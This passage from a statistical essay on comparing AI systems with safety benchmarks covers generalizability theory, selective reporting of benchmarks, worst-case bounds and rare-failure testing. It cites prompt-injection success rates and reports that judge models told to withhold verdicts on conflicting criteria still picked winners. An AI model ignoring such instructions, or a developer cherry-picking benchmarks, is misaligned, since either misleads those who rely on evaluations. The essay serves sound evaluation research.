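| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
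| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% |

In the first column, GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly ahead of Kimi K3, but in the second, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeed more than twice as often as attacks on Kimi K3. The two columns don't necessarily conflict, because the differences in the first are so small that its ranking may be mostly chance. On ordinary language tasks, the ranking depends more clearly on what the attack aims to do. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest success rate for attacks aimed at harmful outputs, 4.1%, but attacks aimed at incorrect answers succeeded against it 19.2% of the time, compared with 9.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. This favours the view that benchmarks are different instruments, since "resists prompt injection" covers at least two properties that can rank models differently.

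A random sample would also reflect the mix of benchmarks in the field. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety. Nine mainly concern risks from several agents interacting, seven concern attacks on an agent's memory or failures of it, and four concern direct misuse. None is mainly about robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when a task is reworded. A random draw from this catalogue would give interacting agents more than twice the weight of direct misuse and give robustness almost none, even if nobody had decided that these were the right priorities.

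### Generalizability theory

Rank correlations ignore the size of differences between models, but generalizability theory takes it into account. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for psychological and educational tests. The analyst splits the variance of scores into consistent differences between models, differences between benchmarks, interactions between the two, and a remainder. The generalizability coefficient, G, compares the variance from consistent differences between models with all the variance that could change their ranking.

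In the simplest case, every model takes every benchmark, and

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction and remainder)/m)

where m is the number of benchmarks. Differences in benchmark difficulty drop out. The reliability figures given earlier for judges and agent leaderboards are coefficients of this type. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the formula with judges in place of benchmarks and treats 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individual models and 0.70 for decisions about groups.

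G can be low either because the benchmarks order the models differently or because the models hardly differ. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, one safety measure had a G of only 0.60 because nearly all models scored close to the maximum, not because the judges disagreed.

Gringras applied the theory to the four safety benchmarks described earlier, one of which tests for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organize a model's work, for instance by splitting a question into parts. With two things varying, the formula has more terms. For m benchmarks and s scaffolds,

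G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/m + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(remainder)/(ms))

Gringras obtained a G of 0.251. The variance between models was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, while the reported figures imply a standard deviation of roughly nine points for the model-by-benchmark interaction. A model's score on a benchmark therefore depends much more on strengths and weaknesses specific to that benchmark than on any general level of safety.

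The same study also breaks down the variance over all 60,112 individual responses. The model-by-benchmark interaction accounts for only 1.9% of it, but the models' general differences account for even less, 1.5%. Both shares are small because 77.6% of the variance is between single responses under the same conditions, which averaging removes, and another 15.1% comes from differences in difficulty, which don't affect the comparison between models.

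The coefficient is very uncertain because it rests on the same five models. When Gringras resampled them, the 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data are compatible both with an average that is worthless for ranking and with a very reliable one. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised G to 0.58. Including a sixth model with missing results gave 0.37, and using the data before exclusions gave 0. The intervals for all three estimates also included zero.

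Gringras projected a G of 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. This implies that nearly all the error comes from the choice of benchmarks. If so, a study would need about 28 benchmarks to reach a G of 0.70 and about 48 to reach 0.80. Finding 48 independent benchmarks would be difficult, and these figures are at least as uncertain as the original estimate.

This weakens the sampling view but doesn't refute it, since a common order may exist and only become clear with a large suite. It doesn't affect the fixed-suite view, which doesn't count the interaction as error. Gringras prefers to report each model's result on each benchmark and under each scaffold, which fits the view that the benchmarks are different instruments. The scaffold results also support that view. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts and often drops the answer options from them. On the same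 sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Correcting for average difficulty would shift both scores in the same direction, so it can't account for these opposite changes.

### Choosing a suite to suit a system

So far the changes to the suite have been accidental or experimental, but a developer may also choose benchmarks with the result in mind. In the running example, A leads B by an average of 0.03 over eight benchmarks. Suppose somebody publishes the results for only some of them.

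| Benchmarks published | Possible selections | A leads | Tie | B leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 56 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 62 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 56 | 46 | 2 | 8 |

If five of the eight benchmarks were picked at random, B would lead with a probability of only 1 in 56. B's developer can always find the one selection that puts B ahead by dropping the three benchmarks on which A has its largest leads. A reader who sees only the published five cannot tell whether they were picked at random or to favor B. Replacing benchmarks changes the ranking more easily than dropping them. Swapping the first benchmark, where A leads by 0.10, for one on which B leads by 0.15 would put B ahead overall.

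A real pool allows far more selections. InfiX AI chose 23 benchmarks from 44 candidates, which can be done in about two trillion ways, or fewer if each subject needs a minimum number. A developer trying to beat a single rival can easily search a pool of any size by sorting the benchmarks by the rival's lead and dropping those with the largest leads first. With many rivals the search is harder, because a benchmark that hurts one may help another. But on the Open LLM Leaderboard, dropping one benchmark was enough to move the leader out of first place, and a developer could have honestly defended dropping it by citing its 0.96 correlation with BBH.

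The fixed-suite view is the most vulnerable to someone choosing benchmarks for their results, since a claim about five named benchmarks remains true even if they were picked to favour system B. The problem is easier to see under the random-sample view, whose p-values assume that the results did not influence the selection. Allowing for a limited number of bad benchmarks gives some protection, but only against faults in the published suite. If B's developer drops three benchmarks from eight, the remaining five may all be sound, so this allowance would not correct for the omission. An evaluator can prevent most of this selection by naming the suite before running it, and can help readers detect it by publishing the results for the whole pool.

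### The winner's curse

Honest evaluators also overstate leads when they run many systems and report the best, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The highest score is probably high partly because the benchmarks happened to favor that system, so its lead tends to shrink on new ones.

Suppose ten systems are equally safe over the whole population of benchmarks. In the running example, the standard error of the difference between two systems is 0.0215, so if their errors are independent and equally large, each system's standard error is 0.0215/√2, or about 0.015. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top-ranked system would therefore appear, on average, 2.3 percentage points safer than the average system.

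The size of the winner's curse depends on what the claim covers. If it covers only the eight benchmarks, item noise is the only remaining source of error, and the same calculation gives an overstatement of 0.6 points. A laboratory that reports its best model's score on a named suite therefore overstates performance on that suite only slightly, but the score may overstate the model's safety in general by much more.

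Under generalizability theory, the best estimate of a model's true distance from the average is G times the observed distance, provided the models' true levels and the errors are both roughly normal. In Gringras's study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe responses 80.5% of the time, about nine points more than the average of the five models with complete results. With a G of 0.251, its expected lead on new benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind would be a little over two points. The expected lead would be about eight points with a G of 0.879, the top of the interval, and zero with a G of zero.

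An evaluator can also split the suite at random and use one half to pick the winner and the other to estimate its lead. This removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. With four benchmarks left for the estimate, the standard error in the running example rises from 0.0215 to about 0.03. When the benchmarks come in families, each family should stay in one half. Otherwise, the lead may be estimated partly on near-duplicates of the benchmarks used to pick the winner, which would bring back some of the bias.

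If a claim fixes the mix of benchmarks, for instance at five on harmful requests and three on needless refusal, the evaluator should use stratified resampling, which means resampling within each kind and keeping those numbers constant. Differences between the two kinds then no longer count as sampling error. With the eight benchmarks divided this way, the formula for a stratified sample gives a standard error of 0.012 for A's lead, and the 95% interval narrows from (−0.021, 0.081) to about (−0.001, 0.061). This example overstates the benefit of the method, because the division happens to separate A's wins from its other results. The narrower interval is also only as well justified as the five-to-three mix.

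## Whether worst-case bounds can settle safety comparisons

When rankings depend on the choice of benchmarks, an evaluator can report the worst case over all the suites someone might reasonably have chosen. The four views disagree about how much the evaluator can then conclude. If the suite is the whole target, no other suite matters and A keeps its lead of 0.03, but if part of the suite may be unrepresentative, even a much larger lead may disappear in the worst case.

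Jansen and colleagues built the robust GSD test for this purpose. Its published applications compare classifiers, text-generation methods and groups of survey respondents, but none appears to involve a suite of safety benchmarks. Related work covers parts of the problem. Nitsure and colleagues used dominance tests to compare the toxicity of language models' outputs, but did not account for unrepresentative prompts. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces one prior distribution with a family of priors and reports upper and lower bounds on the posterior. This accounts for uncertainty about the prior, but not about the benchmarks.

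Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, came closest to a worst-case check of the claim "A is safer than B". They ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and needless refusal. They tested each benchmark in up to 48 configurations, varying the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. The claim passes for a pair of models if no configuration reverses it. On every benchmark, it failed for at least one of the three pairs. On XSTest, which measures needless refusal, the configurations produced all six possible rankings of the three models.

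The check counts any reversal, however small. Most of the benchmarks had 295 items. With the same item spread as in the running example, the standard error of a difference would be about three points, so some reversals may be due to chance. The result also depends on which configurations count as reasonable. When Li, Fan and Zhuang scored TruthfulQA only by the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, all 12 configurations put the models in the same order.

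### Small suites

The comparison of 12 models as AI agents used four safety benchmarks, and HELM Safety uses five. A test that swaps the labels of systems A and B within benchmarks has 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements when there are four benchmarks. Even if A wins on all four, the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/16, or 0.0625, so the test can never reject at the 0.05 level. With five benchmarks the minimum is 1/32, or 0.031. A dynamic test against six rivals has a level of 0.0083 per rival, so it needs at least seven benchmarks, which lower the minimum to 1/128, or 0.0078.

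Pooling the scores makes the lowest possible p-value 0.014, because there are 70 ways to split eight scores into two groups of four. When the test compares averages, A reaches that value only if its lowest score on any benchmark is above B's highest.

Allowing for contamination makes the requirements much stricter. With k suspect benchmarks among s, the gap required between the real and reshuffled values of d is 2k/(s − k), or 4k/s under the more cautious rule. For 12 benchmarks, these come to:

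| Suspect benchmarks | Gap of 2k/(s − k) | Gap of 4k/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 2 of 12 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 of 12 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The four rejections on OpenML had d between −0.34 and −0.44. In a suite of 12, a rejection with d of that size would hold with at most one or two suspect data sets, even under the looser threshold and before allowing for chance.

If utility equals the score, a lead of size |d| can tolerate one suspect benchmark only if the suite has more than 1 + 2/|d| benchmarks. A lead of ten points therefore requires at least 22 benchmarks, and A's lead of three points requires at least 68, which few safety suites have.

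### Bounds on A's lead

An evaluator can also bound A's average lead directly, without a test. Suppose that the eight benchmarks represent a share 1 − g of the population, that A's lead there is exactly 0.03, and that nobody has tested the remaining share g. If A's average lead on the untested part is no lower than −L, the lowest possible lead overall is

(1 − g) × 0.03 − gL

This is positive when g is below 0.03/(0.03 + L). If the only limit is that scores lie between 0 and 1, L is 1, and A's lead is guaranteed only when the untested share is below about 3%. If the untested part can be no worse for A than the worst benchmark so far, L is 0.08, and the lead is guaranteed up to an untested share of about 27%.

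The calculation is different if the suite includes benchmarks from outside the population, rather than missing some from within it. Suppose that up to k of the eight benchmarks are from outside, that they were included regardless of the results, and that the others represent the population fairly. In the worst case, the outside benchmarks are the k where A's lead was largest. A's average lead is 0.020 without the top one, 0.008 without the top two, and −0.004 without the top three. A therefore stays ahead if no more than two of the eight are from outside, and this calculation requires no guess about how bad an unseen result could be. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, show more generally that errors of this kind leave a population average undetermined but often still allow bounds on it.

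These figures leave out sampling noise. If we treat the eight benchmarks as a random sample, the 95% interval for A's lead across the population of benchmarks starts at −0.021, so the lead is not established. The bounds are more useful if we assume that the eight benchmarks fully cover one part of the population. Only item noise then remains, and the interval starts at 0.019. If A's lead on the covered part is 0.019, it survives an untested share of up to 1.9% with L = 1 and up to 19% with L = 0.08.

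### Choosing the limit and the share

Setting L to 1 requires no knowledge of the untested part. It fits a case where someone may discover an attack that always works on A and never on B. A limit of 0.08 is harder to defend, because even a ninth benchmark from the same population as the other eight would have a 1/9 chance of being the worst of the nine for A. If it came from somewhere else, the eight results would provide little evidence about it.

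An evaluator therefore needs some other reason for a tight limit. For example, A and B might be two versions of one model behind the same safety filter, or a small pilot study might have covered the missing topics. A tight limit is easier to justify because L applies to A's average over the whole untested part, so A could do much worse than the limit on single benchmarks as long as it did better on others.

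*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) provides some evidence of how much results can differ between sets of prompts. It updates a 2024 benchmark that sorts harmful requests by the risks named in laws and company policies. Naphade and colleagues tested 14 models on the old English prompts and on rewritten ones, using the same judge. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.08 higher than Llama 3.3 70B on the old prompts and 0.15 lower on the new ones. Of the 90 pairs of models with different scores, 15 changed order.

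Differences within one category can be larger still. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B both averaged 0.53 on the new benchmark, but on requests about monetized sexual content they scored 0.06 and 0.75. Category scores are noisy, since each narrow risk has only two prompts, in four languages. If A could trail B by these amounts on the untested part, its lead would survive the following shares:

| A's lowest average lead on the untested part | Reason for the limit | Untested share that A's lead survives |
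|---|---|---|
| −1 | Scores lie between 0 and 1 | 2.9% |
| −0.69 | Gap in one category between two models with equal averages | 4.2% |
| −0.15 | Gap between two models after a rewrite of the prompts | 17% |
| −0.08 | Worst of the eight benchmarks | 27% |

The update also gives a rough idea of how much a suite may leave out. To keep up with new regulation, Naphade and colleagues added 21 risks to the original 314, including the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. The 2024 version therefore lacked about 6% of the current list. If a suite omitted that share of the risks, A would keep its overall lead unless it trailed B by more than about 0.45 on the missing ones. But this estimate counts every risk equally, and the list includes only harms that appear in official documents.

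### Benchmarks as units or as measures

Garces Arias and colleagues used prompts, not benchmarks, as the units of the GSD test. An evaluator could do the same with a safety suite and treat each benchmark as a separate measure. GSD would then require every benchmark's scorer to score every prompt, as in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment. Where it makes no sense to apply one benchmark's scorer to another's prompts, the evaluator can test each benchmark separately and require A to win on all of them.

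| | Benchmarks as units | Benchmarks as measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size in the running example | 8 benchmarks | 1,000 prompts per benchmark |
| Effect of adding a benchmark | The test gains power | Dominance becomes harder to achieve |
| Effect of one bad benchmark | It distorts one draw in eight | It can rule out dominance by itself |
| Reach of the result | Other benchmarks from the same population | Other prompts of the same kinds |
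| Result for A and B | Undecided | Neither dominates |

The last row follows from the standard errors. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error on each benchmark is about 0.016. A leads by more than three standard errors on four benchmarks, and B leads by five standard errors on the last. Item noise is very unlikely to explain these gaps, so the evaluator can be confident that neither system dominates. A buyer still can't tell from this which system to choose.

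A few bad prompts also matter less in a large sample. With ten suspect prompts among 1,000, the looser threshold is 0.02, compared with 0.29 for one suspect benchmark among eight. But a faulty scorer affects every prompt it grades, so an allowance for ten bad prompts doesn't cover it.

Dominance may be very rare when there are many measures. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that no provider led in all ten of its safety domains. Even the six models with the highest averages responded safely less than half the time in privacy and impersonation.

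The category scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* show that dominance can still occur. Twelve of its models received the prompts (a filter blocked every prompt to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). Of the twelve, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average, 0.89. Nine of the other eleven scored no higher than it in any of the 43 categories, so no choice of category weights could put them ahead of it. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better on advice in regulated industries, and Llama 3 8B, which did better on erotic content.

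Claude Haiku 4.5 dominates in the observed scores, but some of its leads are only a point or two, so a significance test on every category would probably not confirm that dominance. One judge graded all the responses, so a fault in that judge could affect every category. The benchmark also gives refusals the top score, so it can't show whether the model refuses harmless requests too.

### A range of weights

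An evaluator who finds dominance too strict and a single set of weights too arbitrary can allow a range of weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this for pairs of responses that people or language models have rated on several criteria. They calculate the lowest and highest weighted difference over all admissible weights and give a verdict only if both favour the same response. If the interval between the two contains zero, the rating scheme doesn't determine a winner.

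They applied three such rules to HUMAINE, a data set in which people compared AI responses on four criteria, one of which combines trust, ethics and safety. Each rater also named an overall winner. A rule's error rate is the share of its verdicts that contradict the rater's overall choice, leaving out ties.

| Rule | Share of 30,425 comparisons with a verdict | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better on at least one criterion and worse on none | 78.0% | 0.87% |
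| Each weight between 0.20 and 0.40 | 80.5% | 0.97% |
| Wider range, with up to 0.55 for safety | 79.7% | 0.92% |

The last two rules differ when three criteria favour one response and the fourth favours the other. If no weight exceeds 0.40, the three have a combined weight of at least 0.60, so their response wins by at least 0.20. If safety can have a weight of 0.55, the other three may have only 0.45, and their response could lose by 0.10. The safety-protective rule therefore gives no verdict in all 238 cases where safety alone opposes the other criteria. It still gives one in the 518 cases where a different criterion opposes the other three.

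The published counts imply that raters sided with safety against the other three criteria in 14 of 225 cases, or 6.2%. They sided with a single other criterion against the rest in 2.8% of cases. Withholding a verdict therefore avoided more errors when safety conflicted with the other criteria. But an error here means a disagreement with the raters, who seldom let safety decide, and a regulator might want to give safety more weight than they did.

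Evaluators should calculate such verdicts rather than leave them to a language model. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact criterion scores and told them to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In a similar test, however, models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

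The same approach works for A and B. B's best case gives the highest weight to the three benchmarks on which A doesn't lead and the lowest weight to the other five. If no benchmark can count more than twice as much as another, A's lead is at least 0.013. A stays ahead unless some benchmarks count more than 3.4 times as much as others. Someone who thinks the eight benchmarks matter about equally can therefore say that A did better on this suite without defending exact weights. This conclusion doesn't account for item noise or apply to other benchmarks.

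### "Not dominated" and "similarly safe"

If a test rejects, for every rival, the hypothesis that the rival dominates A, a deployer may keep A on the shortlist. The result doesn't show that A is safer than any rival, or that it is safe enough to use. Failing to reject one of these hypotheses doesn't justify excluding A, because it may only mean that the suite is small.

Regulators sometimes need to know whether a new system is at least about as safe as an old one. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI publish summaries of their safety work where this is needed to reduce risks, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes an exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can also avoid external evaluation by showing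 that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is part of that case.

A non-significant difference isn't enough to show that a new system is acceptably close to the approved one. The regulator should instead set a margin, the largest shortfall it will accept, and check whether the whole interval for the new system's lead lies above the negative of that margin. If B is the approved system and A the new one, the interval runs from −2.1 to 8.1 points. A passes with a margin of 2.5 points, even though the interval includes zero, but fails with a margin of 2 points. Because the outcome can depend on the margin, the regulator has to choose it before seeing the results.

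The same check can include an allowance for untested benchmarks. With an untested share of 3% and L = 0.08, the lower end falls to −0.023, which is still within the 2.5-point margin, so A passes. With L = 1, it falls to −0.050, and A fails. So even where a worst-case analysis can't show that A is safer than B, it can support the claim that A is not much less safe, but only if someone can defend a tight limit.

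Imprecise results do less harm if a regulator uses them to decide which systems to examine more closely. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining safety benchmarks with capability thresholds when looking for systemic risks. A regulator could then investigate any system whose worst-case bound is unacceptable.

### Rare, severe failures

Suppose that in every 1,000 responses, A gives 30 fewer unsafe responses than B (its lead of 0.03), but one of A's unsafe responses is catastrophic and none of B's are. Anyone who considers a catastrophic response more than 31 times as bad as an ordinary unsafe one should prefer B.

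The average and the worst cases can move in opposite directions during training. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), safety training lowered a small Qwen model's average harm score from 0.430 to 0.350, but a score for the upper end of the harm distribution rose from 0.707 to 0.738. To prevent this, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) trains models to satisfy a dominance condition on the whole distribution of safety costs. According to a cost model, the resulting models gave a larger share of safe responses than two baselines did. Neither approach can account for a failure that never occurs during testing.

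In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test without failures can show. If a system gives no harmful response to n independent prompts, the 95% upper limit for its harm rate is roughly 3/n. For the 520 prompts of the benchmark AdvBench, that is about 0.57%. The table gives the number of prompts needed for a system with a given harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. The last column is for a regulator who considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If this regulator starts out thinking the given harm rate and half that rate are equally likely, a test without failures must make the lower rate 100 times as likely as the higher one before they approve the system.

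| Harm rate | Prompts for less than a 5% chance of a false pass | Prompts for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for harms that occur once in 100 responses but not for those that occur once in 10,000. Kaur also points out that prompts written from the same template are not independent, so the number of items actually required is higher.

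Comparing two systems' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper bound on one system's rate. To detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each system. If A failed severely once in 10,000 responses and B once in 100,000, neither would fail severely in about 40% of runs over the running example's 8,000 items. An evaluator could not show with this suite that A's rate is ten times as high as B's.

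A clean result also covers only requests like those in the test. Kaur notes that without an assumption linking the test to actual use, it sets no upper limit on harm in use. The contamination model provides one such assumption. If a share g of actual requests is unlike the test, and the system might fail on all of them, the limit becomes

(1 − g) × 0.0057 + g

With g = 1%, this bound is 1.6%, and adding more prompts of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%. For rare harms, a regulator gains more by finding out what the test leaves out than by making it longer.

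### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Worst-case bounds treat the unknown benchmarks as if an opponent of system A had picked them. Real omissions probably favour A in some places and B in others. If an eighth of the benchmark population is untested and neither system is ahead there on average, A's lead falls only from 0.030 to 0.026. The worst case with L = 1 is −0.099. Jansen and colleagues call their robust test conservative. A buyer also has to choose a system, and an inconclusive result doesn't help with that choice.

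One reply is that the errors may favour one system. Developers choose which benchmarks to report and how to run them, and errors from choices made with the result in mind don't cancel out. In *SafetyRepro*, an evaluator could have ranked the three models in any order on XSTest by using settings that other researchers use. We can reasonably assume that omissions favour neither system if someone outside the company chose the suite in advance, but not if the developer of A chose it after seeing the scores.

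Worst-case checks still allow some conclusions. In Zhang's experiment with judge wordings, one pair of middle-ranked models changed order in 84% of resamples, but the safest and least safe models kept their places at least 99% of the time. On HUMAINE, 78% of comparisons could be decided even under the strictest rule. The bounds are mostly uninformative for closely matched systems, where a confident ranking would be hard to justify anyway.

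The width of the bounds has to be worked out case by case. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) studies predictions of how often a model will succeed at least once in many attempts, based on fewer attempts. With 16 attempts per task, the width of the bounds ranged from 1.5-fold to more than 2,600-fold. The paper recommends reporting direct estimates, bounds and model-based forecasts separately, because they are different kinds of evidence.

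Which of these should guide a decision depends on the options available. A buyer who must install A or B today, and considers their possible failures equally serious, can reasonably pick A, because the simple Bayesian model gives A a 90% probability of being safer if the eight benchmarks are a random sample. A regulator deciding whether to exempt A from outside evaluation can ask for more tests instead, and so has less reason to rely on the assumption of random sampling.
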